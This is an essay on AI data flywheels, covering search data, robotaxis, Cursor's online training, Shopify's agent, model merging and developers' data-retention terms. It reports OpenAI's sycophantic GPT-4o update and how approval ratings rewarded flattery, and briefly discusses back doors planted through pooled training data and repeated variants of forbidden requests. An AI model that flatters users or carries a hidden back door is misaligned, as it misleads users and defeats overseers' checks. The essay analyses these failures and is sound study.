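The US court that ruled against Google in 2024 gave more weight to scale than Allcott and colleagues do. It found that Google's exclusive agreements "deny rivals access to user queries, or scale, needed to effectively compete", as quoted in the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Closing Argument* (2025). It later ordered Google to share some search data with "qualified competitors", according to Hughes Hubbard's *Court issues remedies ruling in United States v. Google search case*. But Allcott and colleagues quote the court's finding, based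 on Google's internal experiments, that Google would lose little revenue if its results became significantly worse. Scale could still be vital for a newcomer whose results are too poor to use, but small differences in quality seem unlikely to explain Google's lead over Bing.

A rival can also get some of the benefit of usage data without having the data. Klein and colleagues describe an experiment by Lei, Chen and Sen with a smaller Chinese search engine that used the market leader's search suggestions. When the researchers cut off that access for some users, clicks on suggestions fell by 4.6%.

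### Knowing who made the correction

So far, this section has treated every click as equally informative. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found that Yahoo learned more from each search when it knew more about the people searching. For example, if Yahoo knows that someone searching for "turkey" usually looks up recipes, her click is useful evidence of what other cooks want but poor evidence of what travellers want.

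*Data Network Effects*, a 2019 draft of the work, uses about 80 million Yahoo searches from July 2010. It compares search phrases whose top result initially attracted a quarter of clicks. Over the course of 10,000 searches, the click rate rose by about 8 percentage points when the people searching had long histories with Yahoo, and by about 4.8 points when they had short ones.

Those histories are rough proxies, because Schäfer and Sapi had only a month of data. The average user appeared three times, so a "long" history meant nearly five searches and a "short" one fewer than three. People who search often may also differ in other ways, such as choosing clearer phrases. The result is suggestive, but it doesn't come from an experiment like the one at Cliqz.

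If this holds for AI agents, within-user learning would speed up across-user learning. A developer that had worked with the wholesaler for a year would know that it has several depots and charges costs to each. It could then tell that "Leeds depot" reflected the wholesaler's own rule, while "vehicle repairs" applied to other customers too. A rival that bought the same correction without the wholesaler's history might learn the wrong lesson from it. Comparing developers only by how many corrections they collect would therefore understate the advantage of one with long-standing customers.

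### The larger fleet of cars

Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by mid-2025 it had a fleet of about 1,500 cars. Tesla had by then sold millions of cars that could collect driving data, which should be an advantage because driving is full of rare and dangerous events. But when Tesla began carrying paying passengers in its own robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, an employee still sat in the front passenger seat to step in if necessary.

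Waymo's equipment explains part of this. Its cars carry lidar, which measures distance with lasers, as well as radar and cameras, and they use detailed maps of the places where they operate. Tesla relies mainly on cameras, and a system with only cameras has to learn from examples how to judge how far away a lorry is. Some of Tesla's extra data therefore goes towards learning to judge distances that Waymo's cars can measure.

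Waymo also made the problem smaller by starting in a few areas, testing its cars there with safety drivers and expanding gradually. Tesla had a much harder task because it wanted software that would work almost anywhere, in cars that ordinary people could afford. We therefore can't use the comparison to work out how much each additional mile helped either company, but a fleet more than a thousand times larger wasn't enough to put Tesla ahead.

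For the wholesaler's accounts agent, the equivalent of lidar is access to company records. If the agent can look up whether the company already owns a van, it doesn't need thousands of corrected invoices to guess whether a bill is for a purchase or a repair. A developer with fewer customers might do better by connecting its agent to the right records than by collecting more corrections.

### What live training has added to coding models

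Developers of language models get the most live feedback from coding. Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training it on which suggestions programmers accept and reject. However, each acceptance or rejection contains very little information.

Cursor's larger model, Composer, learns from longer exchanges. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer responded about 10% faster, in addition to the 2.28% rise in edits that lasted. These are Cursor's own figures, and the company doesn't mention any outside check. Artificial Analysis has tested the later Composer 2.5, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes, but it tested the finished product, whose ability comes from much more than live feedback.

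Jackson and colleagues say that models like Composer do most of their training in simulated coding tasks, which work very well because a computer is easy to simulate. Users are much harder to simulate, and live training adds real ones. Live use may add little in coding partly because simulation has already taught the model so much. In a job that developers can't simulate well, the first few months of deployment could add far more.

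The Composer result shows the gain from only one amount of usage data. To show how quickly the returns diminish, Cursor would have to report how much smaller the gain would have been with half as many users. The rise in accepted suggestions at Tencent Cloud is good evidence that training on users' edits helps, but it doesn't show how much twice as many edits would have added.

Cursor's method does favour a developer with many current users in one way. Jackson and colleagues try to train each version of Composer only on records from that version, because older records make training less reliable. Each update also needs a large batch of records. If collecting them takes most of Cursor's five-hour cycle, a rival with a tenth of the traffic would need about two days to collect the same batch. The rival could make the same improvements more slowly, but records saved from last year wouldn't help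 it much.

Longer tasks may make traffic more valuable. Composer now usually gets a user's response within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for hours and receive less frequent but clearer judgments on the finished work. An agent preparing year-end accounts might get one useful judgment after several weeks. A developer would need many more customers to collect a thousand of those judgments than a thousand corrections to invoices, so extra customers would keep improving the model for longer.

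### When users approve of the wrong thing

All of this assumes that training on users' responses makes the model better. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings seemed sensible to train on because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought that changes to memory and newer data might also have contributed.

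OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. This user trial had the same weakness as the training, since both treated users' approval as evidence of quality.

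OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

More ratings wouldn't have solved this problem. Suppose a flattering answer is really 0.2 points worse than a frank one on a five-point scale, but users overrate flattery by 0.3 points. The flattering answer will then score 0.1 points higher on average. If individual ratings typically vary by about a point and each answer gets 100 ratings, the frank answer still has about a one-in-four chance of scoring higher by luck. With a million ratings each, the flattering answer will score higher almost every time. The extra data reduces the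 random error but not the bias, so the developer becomes more certain that the flattering answer is better when it is actually worse.

Accounting agents could have the same problem. A tired clerk might approve any entry that looks plausible, and an agent trained on her approvals would learn to make its entries look plausible. An auditor's objection months later would be a much better training signal. A developer might learn more from a hundred audit reports than a rival does from a million unexamined approvals.

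Deployment still helped OpenAI by exposing, within two days, a fault that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI responded by planning new tests for sycophancy and giving more weight to its expert testers. A developer can use deployment to find faults without treating users' ratings as the standard for good behavior, and finding faults may require far fewer users.

### Events that occur once in a million tasks

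Take the new type of invoice fraud that appears once in a million invoices. If each invoice carries the same independent chance *p* of containing it, the chance of seeing at least one case in *n* invoices is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which is very close to 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. With *p* at one in a million, a developer has an even chance of seeing a case after about 693,000 invoices. After a million, the chance is 63%. It takes about three million to make it 95%.

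The table converts this into time, supposing that each agent files 100 invoices a day.

| Agents at work | Invoices a day | Time for a 95% chance of seeing one case | Average time to collect 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 300 days | 27 years |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 30 days | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 3 days | 100 days |
| 100,000 | 10 million | 7 hours | 10 days |

The advantage of a large fleet depends on how many cases a developer needs. If an engineer can turn a single case into a test and a training environment, the developer with 1,000 agents will probably be about a month behind the one with 100,000. If training needs 100 real cases, the smaller developer will be more than two and a half years behind. Learning methods that need fewer cases would therefore reduce the largest fleet's advantage.

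These figures also assume that somebody notices the fraud, but a successful fraud looks like an ordinary payment. If customers detect and report only one case in ten to the developer, the number of invoices needed for a 95% chance rises to 30 million.

Patel doubted that the millionth agent would see anything important that the others had missed. He is surely right about events that occur once in a million tasks, since 10,000 agents each doing 100 tasks a day would probably encounter one within days. The millionth agent matters only for much rarer events. At the same rate, a million agents would encounter a one-in-a-billion event every ten days on average, while 10,000 agents would take nearly three years.

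Whether such events matter depends on how much harm they do. If a misfiled invoice takes £5 of a clerk's time to correct, a mistake that happens once in a million invoices costs almost nothing per invoice. If a fraudulent payment loses £200,000, the same error rate costs 20p for every payment the agent approves, which could easily be more than the agent costs to run. Rare events also matter in driving, dispensing medicines and operating a chemical plant, where one mistake can kill someone. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one event that rare.

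They matter much less for writing advertisements, summarising meetings or filing routine invoices, where mistakes do little harm and can usually be undone. A developer with a moderate number of customers should be able to learn most of what is worth learning about these tasks.

Even in dangerous jobs, the leader may struggle to turn its experience into more customers. A wholesaler that handles 50,000 invoices a year would expect to see our one-in-a-million fraud once in 20 years. The wholesaler couldn't tell from its own experience which agent was better at catching the fraud, so it might well choose the cheaper one. An insurer or auditor that sees the losses of thousands of firms could compare the agents, and the data flywheel might depend on such organisations publishing what they know.

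A less experienced agent could also avoid some rare mistakes by passing anything unfamiliar to a person. The agent wouldn't need to have seen the problem before, though the wholesaler would pay for a little more of its clerk's time. This works well for a strange invoice from a new supplier but badly for fraud, because forgers try to make their invoices look like all the others.

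## One pooled model or many specialised ones

When a clerk corrects an agent that misfiled a van repair, training on that correction might also make the model slightly better at reading contracts, since both jobs involve checking a document against other records. If data from accounting work improves a model's legal work, a developer with customers in every industry gains most. If it doesn't, one company could hold a secure lead in accounting and another in law.

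Suppose a general developer has 1,000 useful records from each of twenty industries, while a specialist has 3,000 from accounting alone. If a record from another industry is 5% as useful as an accounting record, the general developer has the equivalent of 1,950 accounting records, fewer than the specialist. At 15% it has the equivalent of 3,850, and the two are equal at about 10.5%. This calculation overstates the general developer's total, because records from many industries would teach the same general habits, and repeated examples of a habit add little.

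### What practice at one task does for others

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models in one simulated environment at a time, then tested them in four others. The table gives the results for the larger model, in percentage points.

| Environment used for training | Gain in that environment | Average change in the other four |
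|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58 | +5 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | 15 | +6 |
| TextCraft (a crafting game) | 47 | +7 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 65 | +3 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 22 | −3 |

On average, training added about 41 points in the environment the model practised in and 3.4 in the others. Skills transferred much better between some environments. Practice at SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points, because the model had learned to search for the key details instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search box. But practice at BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 29 to 10, because BabyAI lists the available actions at every step and the model had come to depend on the list.

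*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary tests at Meta in which scores in unfamiliar environments fell as scores in the practised one rose. Realism mattered less than one might expect. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, prepared a model for a simulated science laboratory better than ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, even though the laboratory tasks resemble chores. Training carried over best when the model had to pick out what mattered from a lot of information and plan a long series of actions. Adding irrelevant details to an environment also made the training more useful elsewhere.

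Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for transfer in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*. They built a simulated online seller of computer parts and trained GLM 4.6, a much larger model, on 1,000 customer-support tasks. Its pass rate on new tasks at the same firm rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also gained 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside benchmarks. One of these tests retail customer service, which is nearly the same job, but another covers 32 software applications. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which makes training environments, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

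One reported failure shows how a lesson from one task might carry over to another. Asked to find every order for a product in November, GPT-5.2 ran a search that could return at most ten results. It got exactly ten, going back only to 18 November, and treated the list as complete. A model that learned to check for more results would also do better when a wholesaler asked it to find every invoice from a supplier.

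Studies of reasoning suggest that how much a model benefits from training on other subjects depends on what it already knows. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, coding and science improved when a model trained on other subjects, while logic, simulation and work with tables improved mainly when it trained on those tasks. Its explanation is that models see plenty of mathematics, code and science in their original training text, so practice at almost anything can bring that knowledge out. *When Domains Interact* (2026) suggests a similar reason for its results on logic tests, where training on logic took a model to about 97% while training on mathematics or science left it at roughly 30%.

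If this explanation is right, transfer is weakest for the jobs that most need deployment data. Reed's argument starts from the lack of public records of most work. A model that has seen few records of a job has little knowledge of it that practice at other jobs could bring out. The leading developer in accounting might then face little competition from a developer with thousands of law firms as customers.

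Other results are more encouraging about transfer between subjects. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8%, although it did little for performance on the games themselves. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates guaranteed levels of performance rather than test scores, and finds that training on one subject improved performance on another in nine of twelve pairings. Training on mathematics helped the other subjects most, but mathematics was the hardest to improve by training on other subjects.

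Reed's claim that models become good at what they practise is roughly right about where the large gains are, but too strong if it means that nothing carries over. Mehta and colleagues' result is the hardest to reconcile with his claim, because it involves a large model and tasks close to office work. However, none of these experiments used deployment data. The habits that carried over came from simulations, which any developer can build, so a developer can train them into a model without having customers in twenty industries.

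### Getting many lessons into one model

Even when a lesson would help other customers, the developer has to add it to the shared model without making the model worse at something else. Such forgetting may be less of a problem than it once seemed. When Xi and colleagues trained a model on WebShop and then on TextCraft, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Models that trained in all five environments in turn did about as well as one that trained on a mixture, although they forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA. But five environments are far fewer than the thousands of workplaces a popular agent would learn from.

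Lessons can also conflict. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made a model worse at coding. Firms' rules conflict more directly. The wholesaler charges van repairs to a depot, while the bakery chain might charge them to head office. A shared model can follow both rules only if its input identifies the firm.

One simple way to merge weight forks is to average them. If a thousand forks start from the same weights, the average keeps all of a change that every fork makes, but only a thousandth of a change that one fork makes. Averaging would therefore remove almost all trace of the Leeds depot rule, as it should, but it would also nearly erase what one fork had learned about a new kind of invoice fraud. And since a model's weights depend on one another, averaging two good forks can produce a model that is worse than either.

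Merging forks can also leak secrets. Suppose a fork has learned what discount the wholesaler gets from its cement supplier. If the developer merges that fork into the shared model, a competing wholesaler might work out the discount by asking the model for a fair cement price. Removing the wholesaler's name wouldn't help much if few firms in Leeds buy that much cement.

The developer could keep only lessons that many firms' records support. This would filter out most secrets and house rules, but also lessons about rare frauds. It wouldn't stop a dishonest supplier from posing as hundreds of small firms to plant a back door, because the false lesson would appear to have plenty of support.

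Customers' records also fit badly with the usual training method. Xi, Liu and Mehta's teams all used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts the same task several times. Training then reinforces each attempt according to

(*R* − mean) / standard deviation,

where *R* is the attempt's score and the mean and standard deviation come from the whole group of attempts. An accounts agent files a real invoice only once, so it has no group to compare. Liu and colleagues note that data from deployed models consist mostly of single attempts, which an older version of the model made. To get more attempts, the developer would need to replay the task in a copy of the wholesaler's ledger, with some way of scoring the results.

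### Millidge's hive mind

Patel reports a conversation in which Beren Millidge described a "hive mind" that would keep the specialised models and still pool what they learn. The shared model would learn from the agents in batches, through distillation. Each agent could be quite specialised, with what the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls a "cognitive core" plus the knowledge and skills for its own job.

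Distillation trains the shared model on what the specialists do, which avoids averaging their weights. For example, the developer might give an accounts specialist 10,000 invoices, record how it files them and train the shared model to do the same. It could then repeat this with a legal specialist and contracts. The specialists wouldn't need to have the same design, and something only one of them had learned wouldn't be diluted to a thousandth of its strength. The developer could also leave out invoices that involve a firm's own rules, or label each answer with the firm it applies to.

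The weakness is that the developer has to ask the right questions. A specialist that has learned to recognise a new fraud will show this only if someone gives it a fraudulent invoice. A specialist with a back door would seem normal unless one of the 10,000 invoices triggered it. Patel presents the hive mind as an interesting possibility but offers no experiment to support it.

He suggests how the work might divide between shared and specialised models. It makes sense to teach a model to use common tools such as web browsers once, for everyone, but he thinks people underrate how much of any job is specific to one company. The hive mind would be good at using common tools, but most company-specific skills would be of little use to it.

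Who gains from such a system depends on who controls the specialists. A developer that runs them itself can query them at any time, but if the wholesaler runs its own fork on its own machines, the developer can learn from that fork only if the wholesaler agrees.

### Shopify's agent

Shopify, whose software runs online shops, gives an unusually detailed account of training a model on its own data. Its agent answers merchants' questions about their shops, such as which products are almost out of stock. It writes a query in GraphQL, a language for requesting data, runs it on the shop's records and puts the result into plain English. It handles up to 2,000 requests a minute.

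The training loop starts with a scoring guide that covers completeness, execution, response quality and safety. Shopify recommends that two product experts separately score the same 25 conversations with the guide, and that they rewrite the guide if they often disagree. Shopify then tunes an AI judge to score conversations much as the experts do.

The judge searches real conversations for failures. Several frontier models criticise each failure, an arbiter combines their criticisms into one hint, and the agent tries again with the hint. If the judge approves the second attempt, it becomes training material. If not, human annotators from Toloka, a data company, correct the conversation.

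Shopify trains a smaller model to imitate the repaired conversations, including the reasoning behind them. It then uses reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as the reward. The loop runs every day and retrains all the model's weights on old and new conversations, which limits forgetting. Replaying failed conversations also allows more than one attempt at a customer's request, which normally produces only one.

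| Result | Shopify's figure | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Better answers than frontier models | None | Shopify's statement |
| Lower running costs | About $1 million a year instead of $27 million | An estimate from average prices |
| Faster answers | 38% less time per answer | A load test at 350 requests a minute |
| Less hardware | About 14% fewer chips for the same traffic | Throughput on identical chips |

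The last two results come from compressing the agent's standing instructions from about 6,000 tokens to 1,500, rather than from training on customers' conversations. All the figures are Shopify's own, and the company doesn't name the smaller model it started from or the frontier models it claims to have beaten.

The claim about quality needs the most caution, because Shopify doesn't explain how it made the comparison. If it used its judge, the result would be biased, since the smaller model was trained to score well with that judge. Shopify advises other companies to check their judges against past experiments with live users, but it reports no such experiment for this agent. The cost saving is easier to believe, since a smaller model is much cheaper to run. That saving would be worth having even if the answers were only as good as before.

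Shopify still depends on frontier models to critique the failures that its own model learns from. Its model is also pooled across many merchants' conversations, so a bad answer given to a candle shop can lead to better answers for a shoe shop. Some capability has moved from frontier developers to Shopify, but not to the merchants.

Cursor's comparison with GPT-5.5 is more reliable, because an outside firm, Artificial Analysis, ran the test. Mehta and colleagues' comparison is less direct. GLM 4.6 gained 11.4 points from practice at their simulated firm, which is more than the seven-point gap between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. A modest amount of practice can therefore raise a model's score more than switching to a better general model would, at least on tasks similar to those it practised. Mehta and colleagues tested most frontier models on a different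 set of tasks, so we can't tell whether the trained model would have beaten those models.

### Companies that sell specialised models

Several start-ups now offer to do the work for companies that don't have Shopify's engineers, such as a building-supplies wholesaler. Dina (2026), in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*, reports on one of them, Noeri, which two Stanford professors, Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, founded this year. Noeri's system studies a company's data and workflows. It then proposes changes to the instructions, the tools, the choice of model for each step and sometimes the models themselves, and a person approves each change.

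Noeri says customers own their data and the workflows and models they develop, subject to the licences of any outside models. If the wholesaler's new workflow relied on a rented frontier model, the wholesaler would own the workflow but still have to pay for the model.

There is little evidence that this works. Choi told Bloomberg that a small AI that had learned to use other models beat GPT-5 on a task for a Stanford microbiology and immunology team. Inc. Russia points out that Noeri has published no independent comparisons and hasn't disclosed its revenue or number of paying customers. Another start-up, NeoCognition, has $40 million in seed funding to build agents that keep learning until they reach expert level.

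Engram trains a separate model for each team of workers. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, co-founder Jessy Lin says that much of what customers want a model to learn is private or conflicts with how other customers work. She imagines everyone having their own model, whereas the large developers want a single model that keeps getting smarter. Dan Biderman, the other founder, says a model that has absorbed a team's knowledge can answer some questions in 100 tokens that would take a frontier model 100,000, because it doesn't have to search the team's documents. He gives no measurements to support this.

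Engram needs access to a model's weights, so Biderman finds open-weight models the easiest to work with. Engram could train a closed model only in partnership with its developer, which would then have some say over who could get a specialised version.

### The cost of running a separate model

To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. One read can serve thousands of requests at once, but a chip handling a single request has to do the same read and spends most of its time waiting for it. This causes Patel's hundredfold penalty for a lone user. In his predictions for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only with more than 2,400 requests in progress. The number is high partly because DeepSeek V3 uses only some of its weights for each token, so it takes many requests to keep all of them in use.

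If the wholesaler handles 50,000 invoices a year and each takes a minute, it has about a tenth of a request in progress on average, so it would take roughly 25,000 such wholesalers to keep one of these models busy. Even Shopify's agent, with 2,000 requests a minute, would reach the required 2,400 in progress only if each took 72 seconds, though Shopify's smaller model presumably needs fewer requests to stay busy.

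Given these figures, specialised models make more sense for whole industries, or for platforms such as Shopify, than for single firms. A company that makes accounting software could run one model for thousands of wholesalers. It would still have to handle conflicting rules and keep secrets from leaking, on a smaller scale but among customers who compete directly.

However, Patel's estimate applies only if learning about a company means updating all of a model's weights. Engram mostly trains adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model. Thousands of firms can then share the main weights, so a chip reads those once for all of them and applies each firm's adapter separately. The Leeds depot rule would easily fit in an adapter or a written note, but knowledge of an unfamiliar trade might not. Small firms are therefore at a disadvantage mainly when they need the model to learn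 a lot that no other firm needs.

### When the general model catches up

A specialised model can also lose its advantage when a developer releases a better general one. Biderman expects specialised models to stay three to six months ahead on unusual tasks before general models catch up. That leaves little time to earn back the cost of training. Zhang and Zhang call the wider danger the "Wrapper Trap". A company builds instructions, tools and expertise around a general model to make up for its weaknesses, and these lose their value when the next model no longer has those weaknesses.

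The next general model is less of a threat to some expertise than this suggests. However capable it was, it would still need the wholesaler's records to learn about the Leeds depot.

A firm can also start again with a better model. Shopify could use its judge and its repaired conversations to train a newer open-weight model, and it says its lasting advantage is the loop, not any one set of weights. The wholesaler would find this harder if it had paid a contractor for a single fork and kept neither the corrections nor a way to score the results.

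Even if a frontier model matched the quality of Shopify's own model, it might not win back a customer like Shopify, which estimates that a frontier model would have to become about 96% cheaper to match its own model's running cost. Specialised models are therefore most secure where a firm has a huge number of similar requests, and least so where it has a few difficult ones and would gladly pay for the best model available.

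### Learning tied to one family of models

A company that keeps its own data can still become dependent on one developer's models. In the analysis by Xu and colleagues, experience with a developer's model gives a company a reason to stay, while the developer's openness makes it easier to leave. Which model the company uses next depends on the balance between the two.

If both developers later offer the same price and openness, the company stays with the first when

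*kQ*₁ ≥ *η*₁,

where *Q*₁ is how much it used the model in the first period, *k* is how much it learned from each unit of use, and *η*₁ is the developer's openness in that period. Suppose a software company would have to spend £100,000 to adapt either model to wholesalers' accounts if it had no experience or outside help. Experience makes it 30% more productive with the first developer's model, so the cost falls to £77,000. If published tools make it 20% more productive with the rival's model, switching costs £83,000 and the company stays. If they make it 50% more productive, switching costs £67,000 and it leaves.

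The developer can therefore choose how difficult to make it for customers to leave. Xu and colleagues find that when customers learn little from use, the developer should charge a high fee, publish everything and accept that it will lose them later. When they learn more, it should keep the high fee but publish less, so that leaving is harder. When they learn a great deal, it should cut its fee to encourage use. The extra experience then keeps customers loyal, so the developer can be more open again.

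The analysis treats the rival models as equally capable, and Xu and colleagues don't estimate *k*. They suggest measuring it by giving teams different amounts of experience with one model and comparing how much work each team needs to adapt that model to a new task.

Some of what a firm learns can be easily reused with other models. Shopify's scoring guide and repaired conversations should be useful with almost any model. Its compressed instructions work only with the model it trained them for, and Engram's adapters are also tied to their underlying model. Owning the weights doesn't remove this dependence. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, has counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Xu and colleagues. The owners of those derivatives can keep running them whatever Alibaba does, but if Alibaba stopped releasing new versions, they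 would have to adapt to another developer's models to keep up.

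## Who may train on what customers do

OpenAI won't train on the correction a wholesaler's clerk makes to an agent running on its business service unless the wholesaler has agreed. It may train on the same invoice if she pastes it into her personal ChatGPT account and hasn't opted out. Anthropic's policy is roughly the same. Developers can therefore train on plenty of casual conversation, but on much less of the paid work that a data flywheel would need.

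### What the terms allow

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on individual users' ChatGPT conversations and the tasks they give Codex. Users can opt out, but if they then give a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. People probably rate answers that are unusually good or bad, so OpenAI may still get some of the most informative conversations from users who have opted out.

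For businesses, the default is the reverse. OpenAI doesn't train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls a model) unless the customer opts in. Anthropic promises in *API and data retention* never to train on retained API data unless the customer expressly permits it. Both developers also offer some API customers zero data retention, under which the developer stores neither the request nor the answer after the model replies.

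| Service | Does the developer train on content? | How long it keeps content | Zero retention | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex, individual accounts | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | No | March 2026 |
| ChatGPT Business and Enterprise | No, unless the customer opts in | Enterprise administrators decide | OpenAI offers it through the API | January 2026 |
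| OpenAI API | No, unless the customer opts in | 30 days in OpenAI's logs | For approved customers | August 2026 |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | The user has to choose | Five years if the user agrees to training, otherwise 30 days | No | October 2025 |
| Claude Team and Enterprise | No, unless the customer gives permission | The customer's administrators decide | Only for Claude Code, on some Enterprise accounts | November 2026 |
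| Claude API | No, unless the customer gives permission | 30 days on the standard setting | By arrangement, but the strongest models need special authorisation | November 2026 |

Anthropic had set itself apart from competitors by not training on consumers' chats, according to heise online's *Opt-out required*. It then gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to choose whether to allow such training, and they couldn't keep using Claude after that date without choosing (Anthropic, 2025). Claude 3 Opus had overtaken GPT-4 in early 2024, so Anthropic had already reached the frontier without most of the consumer data that OpenAI could use. Presumably it changed its policy because it expected the data to help anyway.

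Google and Microsoft made a similar distinction in their 2025 terms. Google could improve its products with what people sent to the free tier of its Gemini API, but not with what they sent to the paid tier. Microsoft trained on consumers' Copilot conversations unless they opted out, but didn't train its general models on prompts from Microsoft 365 business customers.

A developer that promises not to train on customers' data may still keep it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* gives the example of the *New York Times*'s copyright suit, in which a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect its zero-retention customers, because it had never kept their data. Under the standard terms, customers have to trust the developer not to train on their data for as long as it holds the records.

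Zero retention also limits how an agent can learn for one customer. A developer that stores nothing can't remember the Leeds depot rule for the wholesaler. Anthropic's memory tool works under zero retention, but the customer stores the notes. Its hosted agents don't qualify for zero retention because they keep transcripts until the customer deletes them. If the wholesaler wants its agent to learn, either it or the developer must keep the lessons, and the lock-in that Patel describes arises only if the developer keeps them.

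### Why a share of use can mislead

Suppose one developer's models do 10 million tasks a day, 9 million of them for businesses that have kept the default settings, which exclude their data from training. A rival's models do 5 million, 4 million of them for individuals. If a quarter of individuals opt out, the first developer may train on 750,000 tasks a day and the rival on 3 million, four times as many, even though the rival's models do half as many tasks.

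Those 3 million records may be less valuable than the 9 million closed to training. Most of them might be birthday poems and holiday plans, while the closed records include contracts, diagnoses and company accounts. The firms with the most valuable work also tend to have the strongest reasons to withhold it. A law firm owes its clients confidentiality, and a bank must satisfy its regulators. Even the wholesaler would have to consider its suppliers, whose prices appear on every invoice. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* requires any business that opts in to confirm that it has the permissions it needs. An accounting-software company would need permission from thousands of its own customers before sharing their records.

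Programming is a partial exception. A freelance programmer can use Codex or Claude Code on an individual plan, so her paid work falls under consumer terms. AI developers can therefore collect corrections to real code without negotiating with any large company. This may be another reason, besides the ease of checking code, why live feedback has gone furthest in programming.

The terms also weaken the explanation that Anthropic's strength comes from its business customers' corrections. Those corrections may be more useful than the public's, but Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. If most of its programming customers have not given it, the number of corrections they make is a poor measure of what Anthropic's models have learned from them.

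Consumer accounts may become a better source of data on office work. When Anthropic revised its consumer privacy policy in July 2026, it added details about Claude carrying out longer tasks and working with people's other apps, according to *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Someone who runs a small business from a personal account could produce records much like the wholesaler's. In *A Stargate for Data*, Will DePue, an AI researcher, expects data flywheels in consumer products to be "massive". If he is right, developers with many individual users but a small share of the business market might learn more about office work than that share suggests.

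### What a developer can learn without the content

A developer learns something from serving a firm even if it never trains on the firm's work. It has to count requests and tokens to bill customers, so it knows which models they choose and when they stop using them. It can also count requests that fail for technical reasons. If Claude Code's metrics logging is on, Anthropic may keep usage statistics even under zero retention. Anthropic also keeps the results of automated checks for violations of its rules.

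These records show a developer where to look for problems, but rarely what the model should have answered. A sharp fall in use by accounting companies after a new release would suggest that something had gone wrong, but not that the model now files van repairs as vehicle purchases. To find that out, the developer would have to ask a customer, hire an accountant or write test invoices. Demand is easier to observe. If half of all new API customers sell accounting software, the developer knows that accounting deserves more of its research budget.

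A company might try to stretch the rules by having an engineer read stored conversations and write similar training tasks from scratch. Whether that counts as training on the data is debatable, and customers with valuable secrets would surely object. Anthropic's restrictions make this difficult to do with conversations from its strongest models. By default, none of its staff can read the conversations it keeps from businesses that previously had zero retention, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). However, a small group of reviewers can read them through a logged process, for example when an automated check flags possible harm, and Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years.

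### Whether customers will hold out

DePue thinks AI will automate the economy only as fast as developers can collect data about it. Developers can all buy the same chips, but they don't all have the same private data, so like Patel, he expects their models to diverge. He also thinks extra data can become more valuable as a model improves. A dataset that raises performance by 1% may be very valuable if it lets an agent do a whole job instead of 99% of it.

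This last argument fits Patel's prediction for the Dwarkesh Podcast that the returns to being ahead will accelerate, and it gives the owners of data a reason to charge more. One reader replied to DePue that large firms with scarce data will accept only zero retention, and that many would change supplier if they suspected a developer was evading it. The reader thinks these firms would be right to refuse to share their data, because sharing it would turn what makes them special into a commodity.

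Events in 2026 tested this prediction. On 9 June, Anthropic began requiring businesses that use its strongest models, including Claude Fable 5, to accept 30 days of data retention. It said it needed the records to detect misuse, because some attacks become visible only when software compares many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work.

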